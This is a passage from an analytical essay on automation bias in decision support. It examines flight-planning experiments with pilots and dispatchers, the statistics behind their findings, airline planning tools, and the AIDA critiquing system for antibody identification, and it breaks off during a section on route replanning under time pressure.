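The first two cases fit the idea that a suggestion makes people stop looking, but the third doesn't. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route, and four of the ten accepted the poor suggestion. At least three of those four must therefore have looked at a different kind of route in detail before going back to the computer's, so they didn't accept it blindly.

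The count may exaggerate how hard the automatic group worked compared with the others. These pilots started with one alternative on the screen, so they apparently had to add only one more to count as having explored two kinds, while a sketcher had to build both. The difference in the third case, nine pilots against five, is therefore weak evidence that suggestions encourage exploration. The nine are still good evidence that most of the automatic group didn't simply take what the computer gave them.

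Their choices also suggest that they were still judging the computer's advice. In the first case, nine of the ten accepted a reasonable suggestion, and in the second, all ten went in the direction the computer suggested. In the third case, where the suggestion was poor, six rejected it.

In the longer NASA report on the experiment, Smith and colleagues propose that an automatic suggestion affects both how people come up with options and how they evaluate them. In the first case it seems to have affected both. The pilots who received a northern route didn't work out a southern one, and they examined the northern route in too little detail to notice its weak point. In the third case nearly all the pilots came up with another option, so any harm must have come mostly from how they evaluated the options.

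But this evidence rules out only the strict version of overreliance, in which people accept advice without looking at anything else. A milder version fits the third case quite well, since several pilots rejected the western route for a single fault but accepted the eastern one without examining its main weakness. One could reasonably call this relying too much on the computer, and the researchers come close to saying so when they describe pilots who accepted the suggestion "by default".

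The explanation also rests on what pilots said as they worked. A pilot may have thought about the forecast without mentioning it, so his silence about it is only moderate evidence that he didn't. The researchers also hadn't expected the result in the first case, so they explained it after seeing the data. The explanation's main prediction, that making people sketch leads them to think about uncertainty, got mixed support from the third case. Most sketchers avoided the gap, but one flew into it even though he planned in the way that was supposed to protect him.

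Even so, the distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. Nearly all of the automatic group had already looked at some alternatives, so telling pilots to do that would not address the problem. Several of them failed to ask what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. The researchers also found no apparent relationship between how pilots performed and how much flying they had done or of what kind.

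Later researchers reached similar conclusions about other kinds of computer advice. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that when people do worse with a computer's help, the cause may be the complicated ways people make decisions under uncertainty, even though "complacency" often seems the natural explanation. They say that how someone uses the computer's help depends on the details of each decision, the person's skills, the computer's design, and how these combine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* examines complacency in busy people. That kind of complacency also fits the flight-planning pilots poorly, because they had nothing to do except choose a route.

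### What the researchers proposed

The pilots liked the test bed. One said that if his airline had it, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Another said that using it was "like delegating responsibility", which he meant as praise. Layton and colleagues stress that every plan the pilots chose in the first, second and fourth cases was acceptable, whichever version they used. The researchers didn't want to abandon computer assistance, and most of their proposals aim to keep the benefit seen in the second case while avoiding the harm seen in the third.

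For the displays, the researchers recommend choosing carefully what to show and combining data that serve the same purpose, for instance by putting turbulence and precipitation at different altitudes on one display. They object to simply giving pilots more data, because pilots had trouble with the data they already had. Some never opened the wind map, some could not read the wind's strength or direction from it, and some mistook forecast weather for current weather. The researchers think the designer has to make it very hard to overlook that a map is a forecast, and that stating it somewhere on the screen is not enough.

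They also wanted the computer to keep searching for routes, because the sketchers often wasted time and fuel. One objection is that such tools are brittle, and that people who had to do more of the work would stay alert enough to avoid bad plans. The researchers reply that people make mistakes too, and point to the sketcher who found the gap on his own. A designer has to weigh the errors a planner introduces against the errors it prevents.

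The results allow a rough version of that comparison, if one treats these small groups as though they gave reliable rates. On a flight like the one in the second case, making pilots sketch sends 40% of them on a route that uses 3% more fuel, which is an average cost of 1.2% of the fuel for the flight. On a flight like the one in the third case, sketching keeps an extra 30% of pilots out of the gap. Suppose the planner's suggestion is poor on a fraction *q* of flights and the harm of taking a poor route is equivalent to *H* times the fuel for a flight. Sketching is then worthwhile if

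0.3 × *q* × *H* > 0.012 × (1 − *q*).

If one suggestion in ten is poor, sketching is worthwhile when *H* is above 0.36, or about a third of a flight's fuel. If one in a hundred is poor, *H* has to be at least about 4. An airline might well consider flying into a severe storm worse than wasting four flights' worth of fuel, so sketching could be worthwhile even with a planner that is right 99% of the time. But if only one suggestion in ten thousand is poor, *H* has to be at least about 400, and the case for making every pilot sketch is much weaker.

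Layton and colleagues hoped to avoid this trade-off with designs that let the computer search while keeping the person involved. One was a map on which pilots could hide or dim the jet routes that broke their limits, such as those with more than light turbulence, and choose among the rest. This would make routes easier to build, but a pilot who allowed no turbulence in the third case could dim part of the western route and leave the gap between the storms fully lit.

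Another idea was for the computer to find the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, and show them together. The researchers speculated that having to choose would make pilots look at the important data and ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong. It would also remove the default, since the computer would not recommend any single route. Their results cast some doubt on this, because most pilots in the automatic group had already looked at more than one kind of route in the third case, and several still chose a route based on turbulence alone.

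They also suggested an alert to warn a pilot when a route came too close to a developing storm, or a rule to stop the computer from suggesting such a route. Either would have helped in the third case, but only because the designers already knew that forecasts can be wrong near storms.

The researchers raise another objection to both showing several routes and adding alerts. Pilots may fixate on the routes the computer offers and miss a better one it didn't find, or they may not notice that a suggested route is poor. Alerts could make this worse if pilots assume that a route without an alert is safe. The researchers add that a designer has to predict people's errors before protecting against them, and their experience with the first case shows how difficult that is.

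The researchers proposed animations that would let a pilot watch the weather develop over the whole flight, to discourage people from rejecting a route for a single fault. They also suggested a second reviewer, with the crew examining routes that a dispatcher proposes, or the other way around. A second person may start from a different criterion, although both people could be drawn to the same suggestion. Because the pilots in the fourth case reasonably disagreed, the researchers wanted every system to let people build and test their own routes, even when the computer supplies some.

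The more recent *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two ways of helping pilots decide where to land when something goes wrong. In the first, the system recommends an airport, and pilots have to reason backward from that recommendation to judge whether it is right. In the second, the system makes no recommendation, to avoid biasing pilots, and helps them evaluate nearby airports throughout the flight. A pilot using the second system would have thought about the options before an emergency began.

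## Airline dispatchers, and how much the flight-planning numbers show

Dispatchers use planning software every day and write most of the original routes, which pilots may then change in the air. In the United States, dispatchers also share legal responsibility for each flight with its captain. If practice at building routes protects reviewers from poor suggestions, dispatchers should do better than pilots.

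Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the pilot experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. They wanted to know when the computer's routes improved or worsened a dispatcher's planning, and how the dispatcher's reasoning changed. Four years later, Smith, McCoy and Layton analyzed the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together. They concluded that a recommendation shown early can significantly affect a person's decisions, and that a poor one can strongly influence the person to decide badly. This suggests that the recommendations influenced dispatchers too, although the combined result could come mostly from the pilots.

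### A figure of 31%

The abstracts of the two dispatcher studies don't give the number of dispatchers who chose the poor eastern route between the Texas storms. But Smith and colleagues wrote in a 2012 handbook chapter, *Human-Centered Design of Decision-Support Systems*, that users biased by the computer were "31% more likely" to select a very poor plan.

Taken literally, a 31% increase is a small effect. If 10% of people choose a poor plan without help, the increase raises that figure to about 13%. If the chapter meant percentage points, the figure rises to 41%, which is close to the result for the pilots: one in ten of those who sketched chose a poor plan, compared with four in ten of those who had the automatic suggestion.

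The 31% figure is more likely to be a difference in percentage points than a relative increase. If the researchers divided the dispatchers evenly, nine used each version of the test bed, making 19 people per version with the pilots included. Whatever the nine dispatchers in each group did, the number of people choosing the eastern route with the automatic version could not have been 31% higher than the number with the sketching version, because no whole numbers in the possible range have that ratio. A gap of 31 points is possible, however. For example, eight people in 19 is 42% and two in 19 is 11%.

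On that reading, the dispatchers behaved much like the pilots, with perhaps four of nine choosing the poor route after an automatic suggestion and one of nine choosing it unprompted. Counts of three and zero, or five and two, would fit about as well. These numbers are reconstructed and depend on assuming an even split and that the chapter compares those two versions.

### Forming a picture of the weather

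The 1997 analysis also concluded that an early recommendation changes how people assess the situation, as well as how they evaluate the options. Assessing the situation here means working out which storms matter, where they are heading and how far to trust the forecast. People who do this before seeing a suggested route can compare the route with their own assessment, while people who see the route first may look at the weather mainly to check whether that route is all right.

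Three pilots' records from the third case show the difference. S1, a sketcher, first said he would have preferred to wait for the weather to clear, then considered flying over it, and studied the storms for some time before drawing anything. C8, who could ask for a route, looked briefly at the weather and then asked for one. A9, who received a suggested route automatically, compared it with the original route before looking at any weather information.

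Layton and colleagues also counted how many pilots opened each display, and these counts give mixed support. In the first case, all ten sketchers and nine of the on-request group displayed the jet routes, but only five of the automatic group did, a statistically significant difference. A pilot who never displays the jet routes can't see the other paths around the storm. But in the third case, nine of the automatic group displayed them, and all thirty pilots opened the radar map. If the suggestion changed how pilots assessed the situation in that case, it did so by changing how they interpreted the maps. The support for that comes from what they said aloud, which is good evidence about particular pilots but doesn't measure how common the effect was.

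It is even less certain that an early suggestion does more harm than a later one. In the first case, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route whether it appeared automatically or on request. In the third case, four took it when it appeared automatically and three when it appeared on request. Some of the on-request pilots asked for a route almost immediately, so they also saw a suggestion before thinking much about the problem. To test whether a later suggestion does less harm, the researchers would have needed a version that withheld the route until pilots had worked out their own.

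### Could it be chance?

With only ten pilots in each group, the gap between four and one might be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how likely such a gap would be if the version of the test bed made no difference. In that case, the same five of the 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, and random assignment would have happened to put four of them in the automatic group.

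There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to pick which five of 20 pilots these are. The number of ways that put at least four of the five in the automatic group is

C(10,4) × C(10,1) + C(10,5) × C(10,0) = 2,100 + 252 = 2,352.

The same number of ways put at least four in the sketching group. A two-sided test counts both, because a gap in either direction would have been notable, so

*p* = (2,352 + 2,352) / 15,504 ≈ 0.30.

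Luck alone would therefore produce a gap this large about three times in ten. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that probability is below 0.05. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test and reported significant differences between the groups' routes in the first two cases, but they reported no such test for the third. Applying the same test to all three groups in the third case also gives a probability of about 0.30.

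This is weak evidence of an effect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Even if the true rates were 40% and 10%, an experiment with ten people in each group would reach significance only about 15% of the time. Detecting a difference that size 80% of the time would take roughly 40 people in each group. The catch rate is just as uncertain. Six of ten pilots rejected the automatic suggestion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

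Adding the dispatchers may strengthen the evidence considerably. If the combined numbers were eight of 19 against two of 19, as in the reconstruction above, *p* would fall to about 0.06. The other splits mentioned there give values between 0.04 and 0.08. That would be moderate evidence, but it would still rest on a guess at the dispatchers' counts.

The best statistical evidence that suggestions change people's choices comes from the first case, where nine of the automatic group and two of the sketchers took the computer's route (*p* ≈ 0.005). That route was reasonable, so the result doesn't show people accepting a bad plan. But a poor route can look just as good to pilots who overlook the uncertainty in a forecast. It would be surprising if suggestions had a large effect in the first case and none in the third, and this is a better reason to believe the third result than its own *p*-value.

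The researchers sometimes described the third case more confidently than their data justified. In their longer NASA report on the pilots, Smith and colleagues wrote that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it depends on a single sketcher. If a second sketcher had chosen the same route, the ratio would have been two to one. Layton and colleagues concluded that a design had induced 40% of pilots to select a poor plan, which attributes all four pilots' choices to the design. The sketchers' result suggests that about one in ten pilots would have chosen that route without any suggestion, so the design would account for the choices of only about 30%.

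### Baselines, and the limits of a single case

Nine of the ten sketchers avoided the eastern route, but nobody had suggested it to them, so the 90% is a baseline rather than the rate at which pilots catch a poor suggestion. That rate can't be calculated from the on-request group either, because some of those pilots never saw the poor suggestion.

The baseline also makes sketching look somewhat better than it was. Sketchers spread themselves across many possible routes, so few were likely to choose any particular one, good or bad. If the wasteful route around the whole storm system also counts as poor, the comparison becomes four against two, and *p* rises to 0.63. Most people would not count the two routes equally, because wasting fuel is much less serious than flying between two severe storms. But keeping people off wasteful routes should still count somewhat in a planner's favor.

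A larger problem is that the experiment had only one case with a poor suggestion. Adding 27 dispatchers improves the estimate of how people respond to those two storms near Wichita Falls, but not of how they respond to other situations. Other omissions might be much easier to catch. A dispatcher who knows that a runway is closed can reject a plan on that fact alone, whereas evaluating the eastern route required judging how storms might develop. Estimating a catch rate for brittle planners in general would require many cases with different things missing.

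The order of the cases is easier to fix. The researchers could have given some people the poor suggestion first instead of third. If those people caught it more often, that would suggest that the earlier good suggestions had made the others less careful. This matters for airlines because a working dispatcher may have seen thousands of good routes before a bad one comes up.

The flights were imaginary, which could have affected the results in either direction. A pilot responsible for real passengers might examine the gap more carefully. On the other hand, the pilots worked on a single problem in a quiet room, while dispatchers normally have several flights to think about. The experiment also ended when the pilot chose a route, whereas a real crew heading for the gap would have had time to watch the storms and turn away. The 40% therefore measures how often pilots chose a poor plan, and they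 would presumably fly into a storm less often than that.

### What dispatchers know

Munro and Mogford's *Managing variability* gives a better idea of the job outside the laboratory. Over five months, Munro and Mogford observed and interviewed 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three US airlines. Much of what they describe is knowledge that isn't in the planning software.

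Captains can ask for more fuel than the plan provides, and dispatchers had noticed that most captains were consistent in how much they asked for. They kept track of these requests and added the fuel from the start. "Ultimately they're the ones in the hot seat out there," one dispatcher explained. A program that minimizes fuel would treat the extra as waste unless someone had entered the captain's preference.

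Dispatchers also need to know how far to trust a number. They start planning from an estimate of the plane's weight without fuel, which often changes as passengers and cargo are added. At one airline, dispatchers routinely added 1,000 pounds to this estimate so they wouldn't have to recalculate the fuel after every small change. The load planners who supplied the estimate had already added another 1,000 pounds. The software therefore used a weight that included 2,000 pounds of padding, and when a flight was close to its weight limit, the dispatcher had to remember how much of the padding was left.

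Even with this expertise, dispatchers may not notice when a plan has gone out of date. The airlines' tracking tools were spreadsheets with an average of 27 columns for each flight, and the only sign of a new weight was a different number in one cell. Dispatchers copied the old weight into a notes field so they could compare the two, which worked if they remembered to look. Missing a small detail among all the data was one of their greatest worries.

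Dispatchers also don't always have the information they need. In *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) found that airlines benefited when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave them more control over their routes, but less than they could have, because dispatchers lacked the traffic managers' knowledge of where the airspace was congested. Fortune (2021) described a similar gap at Alaska Airlines, where dispatchers used their experience to judge how crowded an airport would be but didn't take into account the flight plans that every other aircraft had filed for the day. A planner with those flight plans could be right about congestion when the dispatcher was wrong, and overriding it would then be a false rejection.

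### Why an acceptance rate is not a catch rate

Alaska Airlines has published one of the few figures on how dispatchers respond to an automated planner in use. Flyways, a machine-learning program made by the startup Airspace Intelligence, learns from past weather, traffic and dispatchers' decisions, and suggests possible improvements to a route while a dispatcher is planning it. The airline tried it for six months from mid-2020, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, Karen Kwon reported in *Aerospace America*.

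It is tempting to conclude that these dispatchers were careful reviewers, since they turned down two suggestions in three. But the acceptance rate depends on how many of the suggestions were poor as well as on how well the dispatchers judged them. If a fraction *q* of the suggestions are poor, then

acceptance rate = *q* × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − false rejection rate).

Only the left-hand side is known, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. The table shows three invented situations, in each of which dispatchers accept 32 of 100 suggestions.

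| Dispatchers' judgment | Poor suggestions | Poor ones accepted | Sound ones accepted | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 68 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 0% |
| No better than chance | 25 | 8 | 24 | 68% | 68% |
| Misses every poor suggestion | 10 | 10 | 22 | 0% | 76% |

The trial's result fits all three equally well. The extra work of accepting a suggestion may also have kept acceptances down. Pasha Saleh, Alaska's head of corporate development, told Skift (2021) that a dispatcher who liked a suggestion had to copy it into the airline's main planning system, which the FAA had already approved. A busy dispatcher might well pass up a good route that would save only a minute or two.

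When dispatchers reject a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for a reason, such as the weather. These reasons could help the airline find out which rejections were justified and identify constraints missing from the program's model. But they don't identify the poor suggestions that dispatchers accepted, which are needed to calculate a catch rate. The program also learns from acceptances, so it could treat a missed error as a success, although its makers filter some of the data to keep it from simply copying dispatchers' habits.

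The airline calculated that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but poor evidence of how often dispatchers catch bad routes, because the average can improve even if they accept a few. To measure how often dispatchers catch them, an airline could have experts review a random sample of accepted and rejected suggestions without knowing what the dispatcher had decided. It could also include known poor routes in simulator training sessions.

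More recent industry reports concern productivity and cost. Skywise (2026) tested its planning software with the cargo airline Kalitta Air on a route from Brussels to Cincinnati and reported a productivity increase of up to 80%. *Southwest Airlines upgrades flight planning and flight management* (Paine, 2025) describes Southwest's move to software that automatically optimizes routes for cost.

According to Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, an interview about planning software, airlines' measures of success include how many flights each dispatcher plans per shift and how many clicks it takes to dispatch a flight. A dispatcher who stops to question a route will tend to do worse on both, even when the route turns out to be bad.

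## Having the computer criticize the person's solution

In the flight-planning experiments, the computer proposed a route and the pilot judged it. During the 1990s the same Ohio State group, now including Stephanie Guerlain, tried swapping the roles. The person solved the problem, and the computer checked the work for errors and commented on them. Engineers call this critiquing, and the program a critic.

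*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defense research agency, distinguishes critics from expert systems by their inputs. An expert system takes in a description of the problem and returns its own solution. A critic also takes in the user's solution, which may be unfinished, and returns comments on it. Irandoust argues that this could ease two difficulties with expert systems. Expert systems break down on cases their designers didn't anticipate, and they leave users to accept or reject a solution they had no part in producing and may not understand. A critic can also be useful without being able to solve the whole problem, just as a spelling checker can find mistakes in a letter without being able to write one.

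The group tested critiquing on a diagnosis task, identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood, rather than on planning. A patient either has a particular antibody or doesn't, so researchers can say for certain which answers are wrong. They couldn't do that for the pilots who disagreed about how to pass the storm near Dallas. A diagnosis also concerns the patient's blood as it is now, while a route depends on future weather. We therefore can't infer much about error rates on one task from those on the other. But in both tasks, the program's rules are incomplete, the person knows some of what they leave out, and somebody has to notice when the rules don't fit the case.

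### Finding antibodies in blood

Some people's blood contains antibodies that would attack the red cells in a transfusion. *Computers to aid blood typing*, an article about the group's work, reports that there are more than 400 of these unusual antibodies and fewer than one person in ten has one. If the laboratory misses an antibody, the transfusion can prolong the patient's illness or kill them.

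To identify an antibody, a technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a panel of red cells whose antigens are already known. An antigen is a molecule on the cell's surface that a matching antibody attaches to. Most of the work is ruling antibodies out. If the plasma doesn't react with a cell that carries antigen K, the patient probably doesn't have the matching antibody, anti-K.

*Antibody Identification (Matching or Exclusion)*, a textbook chapter from Nova Scotia Community College, describes an important exception. A cell that doesn't react is poor grounds for ruling out an antibody if the cell carries only a single dose of the antigen, because some antibodies react only with a double dose. Double-dose cells are hard to find for some antigens, including K, so the college's student laboratories accept three single-dose cells that don't react instead.

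This invented panel, much smaller than a real one, shows how the exception can mislead someone.

| Cell | Antigen X | Antigen Y | Antigen Z | Did the plasma react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double dose | None | None | No |
| 2 | None | Double dose | Double dose | Yes |
| 3 | None | Double dose | Single dose | Yes |
| 4 | None | Single dose | None | No |

This patient has anti-Y, in a form that reacts only with a double dose. Cell 1 rules out anti-X. A technologist who forgets about doses will also use cell 4 to rule out anti-Y, which leaves anti-Z. The plasma reacted with both cells that carry Z and with neither of the others, so anti-Z seems to fit perfectly, just as the route between the Texas storms looked fine on the turbulence display. If the hospital then avoids blood with antigen Z and gives the patient blood with antigen Y, the transfusion could do serious harm.

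### Doing a step for someone, or checking it

The group published its first comparison in 1994. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) described it in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* as a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. One version of the program completed parts of the task whenever the technologist asked. With the other, technologists did every part themselves and the computer critiqued their work. The version that completed steps led to 29% more errors than the critic. Unlike the critic, it induced new errors on problems where its own rules failed.

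The invented panel suggests how this could happen. Suppose the program's elimination rules ignore doses. A technologist who asks the program to do the eliminating gets back a list with only anti-Z on it and has no particular reason to look at cell 4. If she does the eliminating herself, she has to look at cell 4 and may remember the exception. If a critic with the same faulty rule then objects that she should have ruled out anti-Y, she at least knows which cell the objection is about and why she disagreed.

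The automated version resembles the flight-planning system that produced a route on request. In both, the person decides when to ask for help but may not see how the computer got its result. The automated version did only part of the job, but that was apparently enough to mislead people.

The 29% figure compares two kinds of help, so we can't tell from it whether the automation caused errors or the critic prevented them. If technologists working alone would have made 20 errors, the automation might have raised that to 26 while the critic had no effect, or the critic might have lowered it to between 15 and 16 while the automation had no effect. Finding out would require a third group that works without help.

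Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods included an unaided condition in a much larger experiment on computer recommendations, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They describe it in an essay for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They worked under four conditions:

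- with no AI;
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- with AI annotations that marked relevant data in the patient's record;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

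Performance can fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how much more concern people showed for emergencies than for other patients. If unaided nurses rate emergencies 3 points higher, on average, than other cases, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% decline would close it. A 120% decline would turn it into −0.6, meaning that the nurses worried more about the patients who were fine.

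An average can hide the cases where AI makes people perform worse. If nine predictions in ten improved nurses' performance by 60% and the tenth worsened it by 110%, a hospital would measure an average improvement of 43%. That figure would not show that, in one case in ten, its nurses could no longer recognize who was in danger. Morey and colleagues therefore want developers to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

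The misleading predictions hurt nurses' performance even on cases they found easy without AI, which is evidence against relying on reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The nurses had knowledge that the algorithm lacked, but its prediction seems to have kept them from using it. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought the bar had overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

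Most of the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a bad prediction. Morey and colleagues doubt this, because years of experience haven't reliably predicted who recovers from an AI's mistakes. Their experiment makes it more believable that the automated assistant in the blood study made technologists perform worse. But none of its four conditions had the computer criticize the person's solution, so it can't show that criticism would have protected the nurses.

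### The AIDA evaluation

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, the Ohio State group (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases. The treatment group used the AIDA system as a critic, and the control group had no decision support. AIDA's rules were not fully adequate for one of the cases, which corresponds to the flight-planning case with the poor suggestion.

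Across all four cases, the technologists with AIDA gave significantly fewer wrong answers (*p* < 0.000005). According to the group's full report on the evaluation, published in 1999, the technologists who used AIDA gave no wrong answers on the three cases within its competence, and wrong answers fell by 31% on the fourth.

The first result is strong. The second is much weaker, and it matters more for brittleness. In 1995 Guerlain and colleagues called the improvement on the fourth case only "a trend", which usually means that it was not statistically significant. Accounts differ on how many technologists took part in the evaluation. As an illustration, if each group had 16 people, and 13 of the control group and nine of the AIDA group got the case wrong, errors would be 31% lower with AIDA, but Fisher's exact test would give *p* ≈ 0.25. More than half of the AIDA group would also have given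 the wrong answer despite having a critic.

The evaluation is therefore weak evidence that AIDA helped people where its rules failed, though it is reasonable evidence that AIDA didn't do them great harm there. This is still a better result than that of the automatic flight-planning suggestion. More pilots chose the poor route with that suggestion than without it, whereas the difference on AIDA's hard case favored the people who used AIDA. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and each experiment had only one case that exposed the computer's weakness.

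### What the critic did

Guerlain and colleagues think critiquing works because people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. A technologist who has already studied the panel can tell whether the computer's comment makes sense. The group gave the same explanation for the difference between pilots who assessed the weather first and pilots who started from a suggested route.

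AIDA also had technologists commit to intermediate conclusions, such as which antibodies they had ruled out. A program given only the final answer, anti-Z, can flag it as wrong but can't easily identify where the reasoning failed. If the technologist crosses out anti-Y, the program can comment on that step. The comment is also easier to assess because it concerns one cell and one rule. Pilots who received a finished route had no comparable step to check.

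The computer's comments came immediately, so a technologist could correct a mistaken elimination before relying on it, while she still remembered her reasons. Irandoust also mentions that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than criticism from a colleague, because it is private.

AIDA's designers also gave it rules about where its knowledge was weak. For the invented panel, such a rule might flag any elimination that depends on a single-dose cell as unreliable and prompt the technologist to look again. The program can give this warning without having the correct answer, because it only has to detect the kind of case in which its usual rules tend to fail.

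A more recent approach goes further by withholding doubtful advice. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients with help from an AI. In one condition, the system hid predictions that were likely to be unreliable and notified the clinician when it did. This reduced the harm inaccurate predictions did to clinicians' decisions.

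Both approaches require a person or a calculation to identify the doubtful cases in advance. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* explains why designers can't get a complete list by asking experts. A practical system covers too many combinations of data to ask about them all, and experts' answers become speculative when the combinations are outside their experience. Rules about a system's limits therefore work best for weaknesses designers already know about, such as the route finder's neglect of forecast uncertainty.

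AIDA's last safeguard, which asked technologists to support their answers with independent lines of evidence, is more promising for unforeseen problems. The idea came from watching technologists and students work. In *An empirical evaluation of the performance of antibody identification tasks*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (1991) found that those who collected converging evidence had some protection when a common rule of thumb failed.

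In the invented panel example, the technologist could test the patient's own red cells. People don't normally make antibodies against antigens that their cells carry. If the patient's cells have antigen Z, anti-Z is very probably the wrong answer. The technologist learns this without having noticed the mistake about doses, and the critic doesn't need a rule about doses to recommend the test.

If each of two checks lets through 20% of wrong answers, and the checks fail independently, only 4% of wrong answers will pass both. But if the second check fails whenever the first one does, 20% will still get through. Rerunning the same plasma against the same four cells would be a check of that kind, as would comparing a route with the forecast the route finder used to choose it. A recent report from another aircraft in the area would be better evidence, because it could be right when the forecast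 was wrong.

People aren't good at telling whether two pieces of evidence are independent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and partly because they treated a prediction and their own information as independent when the two overlapped. For example, a radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan might consider disease four times as likely as not. If an independent test points to disease equally strongly, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI is only responding to the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. It is therefore more useful for a critic to specify which further test to do than to just ask the person to double-check.

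The evaluation can't show which of these features mattered most, because the AIDA group had all of them and the control group had none. Requiring converging evidence seems the most likely to help when the program's rules are wrong, since it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the error. Immediate comments probably helped more in the three cases that AIDA could handle.

### Where a critic fails

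A critic can't flag a plan for violating a constraint that is missing from its own model. Suppose a pilot sketches a route through the gap between two storms. A critic that checks only for forecast turbulence and precipitation will make no comment. If the pilot ignores the silence, he is no worse off than without the critic. But he may take it as approval and stop checking, which is the error of omission that automation bias produces. He will be more tempted to do this if the critic has already caught several of his real mistakes.

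The same omission from the planner's model can make a critic object to a correct answer. Irandoust distinguishes two ways for a program to evaluate someone's work. An analytical critic checks the work against particular rules, while a differential critic compares it with a solution of its own. In the storm-gap example, a differential critic would have found the 1,000-mile route through the gap. If a cautious pilot drew the 1,060-mile route around both storms, it would point out that he could save 60 miles, which is the same poor suggestion a recommending system would have given him earlier. An analytical critic with rules about turbulence and precipitation would not object to his route, so it seems the safer choice when a planner's model has important omissions.

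Even a fairly accurate critic can be wrong most of the times it objects. If 10 of a dispatcher's 100 routes are poor, and the computer objects to 80% of the poor routes and 10% of the sound ones, it will make 17 objections, nine of them mistaken. If the dispatcher accepts every objection, she will spoil nine sound routes to fix eight poor ones, and if she gets used to dismissing them, she will leave those eight unfixed. She still has to judge the computer's advice, although critiquing gives her more to judge it with.

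A critic also needs a person who can produce a solution. The AIDA evaluation used practicing technologists, and a beginner who can't start the task gives a critic nothing to comment on. The group adapted AIDA into a tutor for students. Obradovich, Smith and colleagues reported that 15 students taught by an instructor who used the tutor went from 0% correct on a test case before the teaching to 87% correct on cases after it. Another 15 used a version with the tutoring functions turned off and improved by only 20%. A critic can apparently help people acquire the skill it depends on, at least when an instructor uses it to teach them. People who work with a critic also keep practicing the task, which bears on Bainbridge's worry about lost skill.

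Nobody in the flight-planning experiments used a critic, but the results suggest how one might have affected the plans. In the second case, a critic could have warned the sketchers who went south about the headwinds, since the test bed had the wind data. In the third case, a critic without any rule about uncertain forecasts would have been little help to the one sketcher who chose the gap, but an analytical critic wouldn't have suggested the gap to the other nine. If this is right, pilots would get the computer's help with the constraints in its model and perform about as well as they would unaided on the rest.

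The drawback is that the person does all the work. Some sketchers already needed several attempts to settle on a route, and a critic would have given them comments to read as well. A blood bank may accept the extra work for a difficult sample, but it would be harder to accept for an airline that measures its dispatchers by how many flights they plan in a shift.

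## Route suggestions under time pressure and from partial models

The pilots in the flight-planning test bed had no deadline for choosing a route. Crews in an emergency may have only minutes, and military planners may have less. Cummings (2011) argues that people compute slowly and are prone to biased decisions, so they need automated help with complicated routes, particularly when time is short. A hurried reviewer therefore has more reason to accept the planner's route and less time to find its faults.

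### Twenty seconds to fix a route

In *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task* (Johnson, Ren, Kuchar and Oman, 2002), participants saw a route on a flat map. The situation on the map suddenly changed, and they had 20 to 125 seconds to move the route's waypoints. Márquez (2007) describes the task's goals in *Human-Automation Collaboration*, a thesis on route planning for astronauts. The new route had to avoid threats, reach its targets within an acceptable time and leave enough fuel. Participants also tried to spend as little time as possible in hazard zones and arrive as close as possible to the planned times.

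The researchers compared three planners with a condition in which participants had no help.

| Help | Arrival time and fuel | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left to the person | Left to the person |
| Timing planner | In the model | Left to the person |
| Hazard planner | Left to the person | In the model |
| Full planner | In the model | In the model |

Even the full planner's route was not the best available, so participants could still improve it.

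The full planner helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time, the differences between the four conditions shrank. The two partial planners led to more routing errors than the full planner or no planner.

An invented example suggests why a route that meets only one of two requirements could be worse than no suggestion. Suppose a plane has to avoid a hazard and arrive in 10 to 12 minutes. The timing planner draws a straight line that takes 10 minutes but crosses the hazard. The participant drags a waypoint out of the hazard, which lengthens the route to 13 minutes, and then has to shorten it without going back in. The hazard planner draws a loop that avoids the hazard but takes 15 minutes, and shortening it may take the plane through the hazard. In both cases, the repair can undo the part that the planner got right. If each adjustment takes five seconds to make and check,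 a participant with 20 seconds gets only four attempts.

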